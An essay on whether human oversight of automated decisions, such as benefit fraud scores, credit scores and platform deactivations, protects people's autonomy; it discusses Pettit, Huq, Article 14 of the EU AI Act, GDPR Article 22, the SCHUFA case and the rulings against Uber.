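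Sparks and Jayaram argue instead that automation reduces domination by removing officials' discretion. In their example, citizens have democratically adopted a rule letting police search anyone under "reasonable suspicion", and people can contest any search. The officer on the street still decides whom to search, so people still depend on his decision. People don't need to flatter a program, but a claimant who depends on a caseworker's goodwill may feel she has to be pleasant on the phone. Pettit wants to eliminate this kind of dependence.

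Pettit thinks officials can have discretion without dominating anyone. His tough-luck test requires that people have equal control and the power to challenge decisions. He also requires that people have good grounds for trusting the officials, and that the laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this is enough, and add that the conditions, particularly trust, are hard to meet in practice. They are probably right about the difficulty, but their standard for avoiding domination seems too demanding, because somebody must always decide what the rules mean in cases nobody foresaw. If any such discretion counts as domination, whoever programs the system dominates people too.

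The most natural reply is that an automated system is only a tool of the people who control it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that living under general criteria fixed in advance is still better than living under case-by-case decisions, because people can at least learn the criteria and plan around them. They concede that a bank which designs its own lending algorithm, with no public control and no way to contest the results, imposes its will on customers. They say automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept.

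Few claimants could confirm that the system scoring them meets those conditions. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) examines how public authorities' reliance on algorithmic regulation can damage each of the six principles that make up the rule of law in the EU. Sparks and Jayaram explain "rule by law" as the use of laws as tools of domination. An agency that changes its automated system's threshold every month without telling anyone has no stable criteria, so claimants get none of the predictability that is supposed to make automation attractive.

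A caseworker may not restrain such an agency much, because it hires her, trains her, sets her targets and can dismiss her if she lifts too many flags. She is like an assistant employed by Pettit's doorkeeper. The assistant may sometimes refuse to shut a door, but the people passing through now have two people to worry about. Defenders can reply that officials have their own legal duties, and sometimes professional ethics and job security, so they do at times refuse to cooperate. An agency that needs hundreds of people to carry out an unlawful policy takes a greater risk than one that needs a single engineer. This is a real check, but it depends on how well the law protects a caseworker who refuses. A court or an outside regulator doesn't depend on the agency in this way, and would usually restrain it better.

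Some theorists would say that whether a human makes the decision is the wrong question. Sparks and Jayaram describe Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but Gädeke argues that he does not dominate the men, because society would effectively punish him for attacking them. If domination depends on unequal standing, a benefits system dominates claimants when its rules treat them as suspects, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program applies the rules.

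### Error correction

The last argument makes no claim about what machines are or what people owe one another.

1. A wrong decision can take away options that a person needs in order to live by her own values.
2. Systems make mistakes, and an overseer can recognise some of them.
3. By correcting these, she prevents more loss of options than she causes when she wrongly changes a correct decision.
4. So human oversight protects autonomy.

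Huq treats Catherine Taylor, whose background checks confused her with somebody else, as the hardest case for his own position. In the episode he discusses, which comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an automated check kept Taylor from receiving federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Most readers of her story will probably want such a person in every office.

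Huq replies that we should look at all the cases a system handles. An overseer who can reverse mistakes can also reverse correct decisions. Huq imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", people whom the system rightly refused but who talk a human reviewer into approving them. If people have to ask for a review, those with money, education and confidence will ask most often, whether or not their complaints are justified. The reviewer then has to tell honest people from dishonest ones, which the system may have done better.

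Huq's main example is American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is suggestive, but disparity is not the same as error, since identical sentences could all be too harsh. Huq acknowledges that we cannot tell which disparities are unjustified without a view of why we punish.

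The disagreement depends on how accurate the system is, because the better it is, the more likely the same caseworker is to make things worse. The benefits system described earlier flags 250 proper claims and 150 improper ones. Suppose the caseworker corrects 60% of the wrong flags (her detection rate) but also lifts 20% of the right ones (her wrongful override rate). She spares 150 people a wrong suspension and lets 30 improper claims through, so mistakes among the flagged claims fall from 250 to 130. If a much better system flags 20 proper claims and 380 improper ones, the same rates mean that she lifts 12 wrong flags and 76 right ones, and mistakes rise from 20 to 84.

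Defenders can object to counting every mistake equally. In the second case, 12 households kept money they were entitled to and might have needed for rent, while the 76 overpayments cost the agency money. Someone who cares mainly about the claimants' autonomy could reasonably prefer that outcome. Huq replies that wrong approvals can harm people too. Money paid to someone who isn't entitled to it could have gone to someone in need, and a judge who releases a dangerous defendant against a correct prediction may expose somebody to a violent crime. So the argument is stronger where a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval, and weaker where the harms are similar. In either case, philosophical argument can't establish how often the caseworker makes each kind of error.

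Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it ironic that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and transport. Huq describes a case in which preferring human decisions did harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to having people decide where to dig. They found defective pipes far less often. The change gave residents more human control over the digging but left more defective pipes in the ground, and it would be odd to call that a gain in their freedom.

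### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also comply with due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means that predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 30 in 100 people with a predicted 30% risk of default do default. Huq admits that the details need more work.

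Huq's proposal would bar the state from using machine decisions where it lacks good data or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Tools for evaluating teachers are one of his examples. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component. This large exception might cover many of the cases that worry defenders of human judgement, including whether an unusual hardship should excuse a missed deadline.

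Where machines are suitable, Huq would rather people fix the system than correct its decisions one by one. If the benefits system keeps mistaking car sales for wages, the agency should correct the data, which would help every claimant who sells a car. Reviewing individual claims helps only those who come forward, and it may let the agency put off the repair. On this view, whether Taylor has a valid complaint depends on whether the system was bad, since any system will make some mistakes. Huq draws a comparison with criminal trials, where we require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" and so accept that courts will convict some innocent people.

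The comparison with courts also supports human review of individual cases. Courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent, but they also let convicted people appeal, and a satisfactory overall error rate would be no reason to turn away a prisoner with new evidence. Similarly, a claimant whose benefit has stopped needs her money before the agency retrains its model. Somebody also has to discover that the model counts money from car sales as wages. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose such faults, and a reviewer who hears the same complaint forty times is well placed to report one.

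The right also leaves gaps unrelated to accuracy. Even a highly accurate system could refuse the claimant without an explanation she can understand, unless due process includes a duty to give one. She also has no practical way to tell whether a well-calibrated system decided her claim, so she would depend on auditors and courts to enforce the right. The auditors and judges would have power over the system, but none of them would decide her claim.

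Adams-Prassl reaches a similar verdict on European law in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He considers the different motivations for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He still wants the law to foster human agency rather than leave decisions to better machines. He proposes involving people before, after and above "the loop", the process in which the system makes individual decisions. In the benefits office, that could mean consulting claimants before the agency buys a system, letting them contest its results, and having someone with authority over the agency monitor the whole arrangement. In the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop might be a good start but often won't work, and doesn't necessarily protect people from bias or error.

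A related criticism in Verfassungsblog (2025) is that EU technology law is based on a naive "human exceptionalism", the view that people should be trusted because they are human and machines distrusted because they seem unknowable.

Defenders can accept much of this and still think the right worth having. A right can fail because it is badly drafted or not enforced, even if its purposes are sound. Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right", but they try to make human intervention work by building it into how organisations govern their systems, so that it depends less on individuals demanding it. Shany points to the right's spread, in various forms, from France to American states, China and the African Union. Lawmakers in very different political systems evidently see value in it, though they could all be making the same mistake. The defenders' better argument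 is that people before and above the loop deal with claimants in general, so the claimant with the car still has nobody to talk to unless Adams-Prassl's people after the loop can change individual results.

### The five arguments combined

The arguments are stronger together, because each can supply something another lacks. Dignity and answerability explain why the claimant is owed more than a correct result, individual judgement explains why a good rule may not be enough, and non-domination explains why the person she deals with needs some independence from the agency. The combined argument follows, with the type of each premise in brackets.

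1. A self-governing person has a claim that those with power over important parts of her life treat her as someone with reasons of her own, answer to her for what they do, and do not hold that power unchecked. (Conceptual)
2. No set of rules or data covers every circumstance that could matter to a decision. (A fact about systems)
3. When her case is one that the rules or data do not cover, honouring her claim takes someone who can see what is different about it, judge how much that should count, and take responsibility for the result. (Conceptual)
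4. Only a human being can be that someone. (Partly conceptual, partly a fact about current software)
5. Overseers have the information, time, authority and independence to do this, and they generally do it. (A fact about overseers)
6. Overseers prevent more serious losses of autonomy than they cause. (A fact about overseers)
7. So human oversight protects the autonomy of affected people.

Someone could reject the claim that only a human can do this work, perhaps because a future system might do it too. Sparks and Jayaram allow that resenting a machine might make sense if it had something like a will. That would undermine the claim that freedom requires a human decision-maker, but human oversight could still protect people if overseers prevented more harm than they caused.

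Someone else could accept the argument that only a human will do but doubt the factual claims about overseers. She would then think that freedom requires a human somewhere in the process who can change the result, but that the caseworker reviewing flags may not be that person. An appeals officer might be, if claimants can reach one in time.

An overseer who gives claimants a hearing does not necessarily protect their income. A caseworker might listen carefully to every claimant and have full authority to lift flags, yet still make more harmful mistakes than the system would have made alone. Another might reliably catch the system's errors by checking pay records, without ever speaking to a claimant or explaining anything. A lawmaker who can provide only a hearing or protection of income has to decide which matters more to people's freedom.

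## The forms that human oversight takes

So far the overseer has mostly been a caseworker who reviews flags one at a time. An agency could also involve people much earlier or later, and give them more or less power. These choices affect whether anyone can see what is different about a claimant's case, answer to her for the result, or restrain the agency.

### When people act and what they may do

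People can oversee a system when they design it, at each decision, as it runs, when somebody asks for a review, or in an audit months later. Some overseers can only approve outputs, while others can override them, stop the system or order a redesign.

Oversight at the design stage affects the most people. In the earlier invented example, the caseworker's reviews still left 100 people wrongly suspended and 80 improper claims paid. Raising the threshold instead would leave 40 people wrongly suspended and 90 improper claims paid, without anyone reading a file. In that example, one meeting about the threshold would do more for claimants than all the caseworker's reviews, at little extra cost to the agency. But it would not help the claimant who sold her car unless someone at the meeting thought of car sales.

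A caseworker who checks each decision at least has the claimant's file, but the value of the check depends partly on whether payments continue until it happens. If a suspension needs the caseworker's approval, the claimant keeps receiving her money until somebody reads the file. If it takes effect unless the caseworker overrides it, a backlog leaves her without payments while she waits. An agency could truthfully call either arrangement human review.

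A supervisor who monitors the system live mostly sees totals. Suppose a payroll file loads twice, everybody's income appears to double, and the system flags 3,000 claims instead of 400. If she has the power to stop the system, she could prevent thousands of wrong suspensions, but she would not notice one wrong flag among the usual 400. Stopping a system can also do harm. People keep their money while a system that suspends benefits is off, but applicants have to wait if the system approves new claims.

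A review on request is the only one of these forms that the claimant starts herself, so it comes closest to giving her control over the decision. She can explain the car sale to an official who can override the result. But she has to know about the decision, realise that she can challenge it, and manage without the money until the agency replies.

Unlike a caseworker, an auditor can look at claims that the system never flagged. The auditor might find that the system has counted car sales as wages for two years, or that the agency has profiled people without legal authority. If the auditor can only order a redesign, future claimants benefit, but a claimant who has already lost her income gets it back only if the agency has to reopen old cases.

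*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a Michigan system that could accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud without a caseworker's involvement. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, in mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of findings in which a human reviewer had taken part. This suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But even with case-by-case review, the error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

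The forms also depend on one another. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish monitoring, or comparing what a system does with some benchmark, from intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to retraining the system. They argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs, developers who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. In the benefits office, the caseworker may hear about car sales, but only an engineer can change how the system treats them. A caseworker with no way to tell the engineer will lift the same wrong flag every week.

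Under their framework, the caseworker may not be an overseer at all. In one of their examples, radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologists count as users of the tool, and the overseers include a senior radiologist who audits their decisions. A caseworker who uses flags to decide claims is in much the same position as those radiologists, so somebody may need to oversee her too.

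### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe these arrangements with a few stock labels. A human "in the loop" takes part in individual decisions, as the caseworker does. A human "on the loop" watches the system make decisions and can step in, like the supervisor on the night of the payroll error. If nobody does either, humans are "off the loop". A human "in command" has authority over the whole system, which the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines describe as the ability to oversee its overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and to decide when and how to use it. In the benefits office, a director who can abandon the fraud score would be in command.

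Writers define "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision, including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They deliberately include people with no real influence, because laws often put such people in the loop.

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the lift between floors, there has been no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. An agency could similarly claim to have a human in the loop because a caseworker signs the suspension letters, even if the software decides who gets one.

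The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" do not refer to the claimant. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), discussing a British parliamentary report on AI, points out that the operator is not the only human who matters. The claimant's agency may depend on knowing that AI was involved, understanding enough to challenge it, and having somewhere effective to take the challenge. An office could have all three forms of oversight without providing any of these conditions.

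### What lawmakers have asked for

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. The survey counts only human judgement about a specific prediction or decision as oversight, so it does not measure how often lawmakers require audits or public consultation.

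Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The GDPR is the best-known example. Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have adopted or proposed similar prohibitions. Measures in Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow such decisions but give the people affected some protection. Twelve of the measures explicitly give people the right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.

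Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Under the 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Green quotes, federal decisions likely to have a high or very high impact had to include specific points at which a human could intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Under such a rule, the benefits office's system could recommend a suspension, but the caseworker would have to decide whether to impose it.

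Ten of these fourteen documents are the ones about American risk scores. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The county stresses that its staff have "full discretion" over which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court likewise allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing because they remain free to decide how much weight to give them. Agencies have a motive to emphasise discretion, since they have less need to defend the score when their staff can decide freely.

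The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". A 2020 Washington State law let agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances, provided that high-impact decisions were "subject to meaningful human review". Crootof and colleagues report that Colorado later adopted the same phrase and defined it as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision.

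A ban on solely automated decisions may require only that a caseworker be present. A discretion rule requires that she be free to disagree with the system, and a rule about meaningful input also requires her to understand the system and think about the case. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Even if they could, only the right to ask for a review gives the claimant a role. More recent guidance sometimes combines several forms. As Crick describes it, the UK government's 2025 AI Playbook says people should keep control of the important stages, confirm high-risk decisions themselves, and have ways to step in or review a result.

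### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers often require a human to be involved in automated decisions without saying what that person's role is. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. The benefits office example suggests how much each role could support a claimant's autonomy.

| Role | What the human does in the benefits office | What it could do for the claimant's autonomy |
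|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Lifts wrong flags, allows for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Keeps her options open, if the corrections are right |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Protects her income from large failures |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a suspension | Helps her understand and contest it, if the reasons are the real ones |
| Dignitary | Treats her as a person with her own reasons | Shows respect, but may not change what she can do |
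| Accountability | Takes the blame for a bad decision | Helps if the same person can put it right |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody checked, or represents human values | Little, unless the check is real |
| Friction | Slows suspensions down | Gives her time to respond, but may delay payments too |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that software could do | None, though it protects the caseworker's livelihood |
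| Interface | Helps her deal with the system | Matters most if she cannot manage the online form |

The corrective role is most clearly connected to autonomy in a medical example from Crootof and colleagues. A system estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if needed. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows this can adjust it, bringing the patient's values into a decision that would otherwise have ignored them. A caseworker who spots a typing error in a claimant's income also does something useful, but the correction has nothing to do with what the claimant values.

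Explaining a decision can serve autonomy or undermine it. A claimant who knows why she lost her benefit can decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. But Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. So a human might make a decision look more legitimate even if her explanation is inaccurate. A claimant who receives a kind but invented explanation may drop an appeal she would have won.

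The person blamed for an automated decision may have had almost no power to change it. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control but able to do almost nothing. A caseworker who has to sign hundreds of benefit suspensions a day has more control than that driver, but still has little time to review each case, so a claimant gains little from knowing the caseworker's name.

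The roles can also conflict. If the caseworker gives a proper hearing to everyone whose case she reviews, she may have no time to check pay records, even though that might catch most errors. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the human to play, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the human is playing it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific than most of these policies about what overseers should be able to do. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers, the companies or agencies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

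Human oversight under the Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among these requirements. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system operates. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

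Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system's capacities and limitations**, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions. The caseworker should know, for instance, that more than six in ten of the flags are wrong.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its silence, without enough regard to contrary evidence. Article 14 mentions only outputs, but a caseworker who assumes that every unflagged claim is fine has the same problem.
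- **Interpret outputs correctly**, using whatever tools are available. A score of 80 might mean that a claim looks riskier than 80% of other claims, which is very different from an 80% chance that the claimant is ineligible.
- **Override the system.** The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case.
- **Stop the system**, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 does not define a safe state. For people who live on benefits, it had better be one in which payments continue.

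Crootof and colleagues complained that, under the draft Act, designers were expected to keep overseers aware of their tendency to defer to machines but had no guidance on how to do so. Article 14 of the final Act still doesn't provide that guidance. They also objected that the draft mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. Article 26 of the final Act now requires deployers to choose overseers who have all three.

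Most of Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, so a provider could comply even if the caseworker approved every flag. The article mainly supports the corrective and resilience roles. It does not require anyone to listen to the claimant or give her reasons, so how much it protects her autonomy depends almost entirely on whether overseers catch mistakes.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, an additional rule bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The recital explaining this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so the two checks may not be very independent. The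 rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People in those settings may have the most to lose, since a wrong match could lead to their arrest or deportation.

### When the duties start to apply

The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted, confirms two new dates:

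- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Besides public benefits, these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Legislators explained that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

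The amending law also relaxed a more general duty to train staff who work with AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

A bank that has a credit-scoring system in place before December 2027 has to bring it into line with the high-risk rules only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. If a benefits agency already uses a fraud score, Article 14 may therefore not apply to it until then. In the meantime, claimants have to rely on other laws, chiefly the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

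## When the law counts a human as having taken part

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. A benefits agency that suspends payments without a caseworker therefore has to meet conditions that don't apply when a caseworker takes part. This gives agencies a reason to include a caseworker even if she does nothing useful, and regulators and judges then have to decide whether she really took part.

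### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided this into three conditions: a decision exists, automated processing is its only basis, and its effects are of that kind.

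*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a legal effect as a change to someone's rights or contractual status, such as the refusal of a social benefit. Effects that are "similarly" significant are harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Even when all three conditions hold, a deployer may let software decide alone in any of these situations:

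- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the affected person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The affected person has given explicit consent.

To base a decision on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion, the deployer also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

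A benefits agency would normally rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, since claimants have no contract with it. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. Article 22 therefore allows a parliament to let software suspend benefits, provided the law protects claimants. In SCHUFA the judges said this protection must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22 itself requires the same three rights when the deployer relies on a contract or consent.

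A person can be involved before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard for someone subject to an automated decision. A brief check beforehand can therefore leave the claimant with less protection under Article 22 than no check. Suppose the caseworker spends two minutes on each flag, and a court considers that just enough to count as human involvement. The suspension is then no longer solely automated, so the claimant loses her Article 22 right to have a person at the agency hear her side. She would have had that right if software had lawfully suspended her by itself. She may still have an ordinary appeal under benefits law.

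### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether deployers must comply with Article 22 from the start or only once somebody objects. Bygrave explained that, under the 1995 directive, countries could let automated decisions continue until a person invoked her right. Article 22 is still worded as a "right", and the GDPR places it beside rights such as access and erasure, which people generally exercise by asking.

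The exception for explicit consent is a good reason to read Article 22 as a prohibition. If a deployer could go ahead whenever nobody objected, it would hardly ever need anyone's consent. Rijo reports that the Article 29 Working Party, in which national data protection regulators worked together until the European Data Protection Board replaced it, read the article this way in its 2017 guidelines. The Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA, calling the article "a prohibition in principle" and holding that a breach can occur even if no individual invokes it.

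Whether the article is a prohibition or only a right to object matters most to people who don't know that software judged them. A claimant who assumes that an official read her file has no reason to object to an automated decision. If the article gave her only a right to object, the agency could benefit from her ignorance. Because it is a prohibition, it binds the agency even if she never objects, although somebody still has to discover the breach and enforce the rule.

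### More than a token gesture

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a deployer cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Human oversight takes a decision outside the article only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, tried to make this test more concrete. The relevant data can include facts the software never received. For example, a system may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or mark a warehouse worker as slow on a day he went to the dentist. An overseer who cannot take such facts into account may not be contributing enough, and the decision could still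 count as solely automated.

The draft defines competence as being able to make the decision and understanding in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. Its questions for organisations include whether their overseers could decide without the algorithm. Few people may meet both requirements in specialised fields like medicine, so the draft suggests that the experts who decide might work with colleagues who know the software.

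Formal authority isn't enough either. The draft describes a manager who receives an automatic warning that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system. Other overseers know how to override the software but hesitate because their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

The draft also covers the stage at which the overseer gets involved. Her involvement tends to be less meaningful if she only checks a finished result than if the software gives her information before she decides. In the benefits office, a screen that shows "suspend" leaves the caseworker less to do than one that lists three payments she should ask about. But the Dutch authority accepts that a thorough analysis of a finished result can still be meaningful, and it warns against using its questions as a checklist.

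An overseer does not have to be right to count as having taken part. A caseworker who studies a file for an hour counts even if they reach the wrong answer, but clicking "confirm" on a flag is not enough, even if the flag is correct. The authority acknowledges that people bring biases an algorithm may lack. Article 22 therefore fits the arguments from individual judgement and answerability better than the argument from error correction. Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about what overseers are able to do, whereas Article 22 requires a deployer to show that a person contributed to its decision about a particular claimant.

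### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

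Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

If the score had not counted as a decision, OQ would have struggled to find out how it was calculated. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed her no special explanation because it had not decided anything. The lender had made a decision, but generally would not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that the score was itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

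Adding a bank employee who signs the refusal letters would therefore not take the score outside Article 22, because the score already counts as the decision by the time she sees it. What bank employees do still matters, because the ruling rests on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If loan officers often lent to people with low scores, the scores might not count as decisions, so SCHUFA's legal duties depend partly on what other companies' employees do.

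The reasoning plausibly extends to an agency that produces and uses its own scores. In the earlier example, the caseworker lifted 180 of the 400 flags, so 55% of the flagged claimants lost their payments. It would be hard to argue that the flags had determined those outcomes. If she had lifted only eight flags, 98% would have lost their payments, and the agency would struggle to show that she had decided anything.

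The judges gave no percentage, and they were probably right not to. A bank's loan officers might work out every applicant's income and debts themselves and still agree with nearly every low score. The bank would then refuse almost everyone with a low score, even though its officers barely relied on it. A high rate of agreement is evidence that people rely on a score, but not proof, so a court has to find out how they reached their decisions.

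### What the reviewers at Uber had done

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud. These drivers lost a significant part of their income, and Uber had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

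Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found these reviews to be only a symbolic act, because Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had or how far they had influenced the outcome. The court did not need proof that the reviewers had been careless.

Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it has the logs, the instructions and the staff, while a driver has only a message about his account. The GDPR supports this by making deployers responsible for demonstrating that they process data lawfully.

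The lack of personal contact is harder to assess. The Working Party's guidelines don't require an overseer to speak to the affected person, and many decisions need no conversation. But that person may be the only one who knows some relevant facts. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud when they appeared to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. A driver might know that the police had closed the road, but a reviewer who looks only at the recorded route might never find out.

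The rulings against Uber and Ola also entitled drivers to information about the systems that matched them with passengers, detected fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. But a district court later found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and the company had to pay €584,000 in penalties, the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

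In a larger case in 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently blocked others because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide how much review is enough.

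Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The company has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so a court may still reach a different conclusion. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, so even if the fine stands, it will have come years after the drivers lost their earnings, and it won't compensate them.

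### The direction of the law

Britain has moved furthest from the EU's approach. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced Article 22. Rijo explains that deployers may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. Deployers must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

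Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. A minister could use this power to settle whether one-minute reviews count.

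For a British claimant, the main protection is now a person who reviews the decision afterwards, rather than one who acts before it is made. She has to request the review and may go without her payments while she waits. But an agency that can automate openly has less reason to pretend that a person is deciding, and a claimant who knows that software suspended her payments at least knows which rights to use. The change would be easier to defend if the new articles required payments to continue until the review was over.

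In its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined what regulation might be needed to safeguard human rights as AI develops. The committee's report of 14 September 2026 does not change the law, so Articles 22A to 22D apply unless Parliament amends them.

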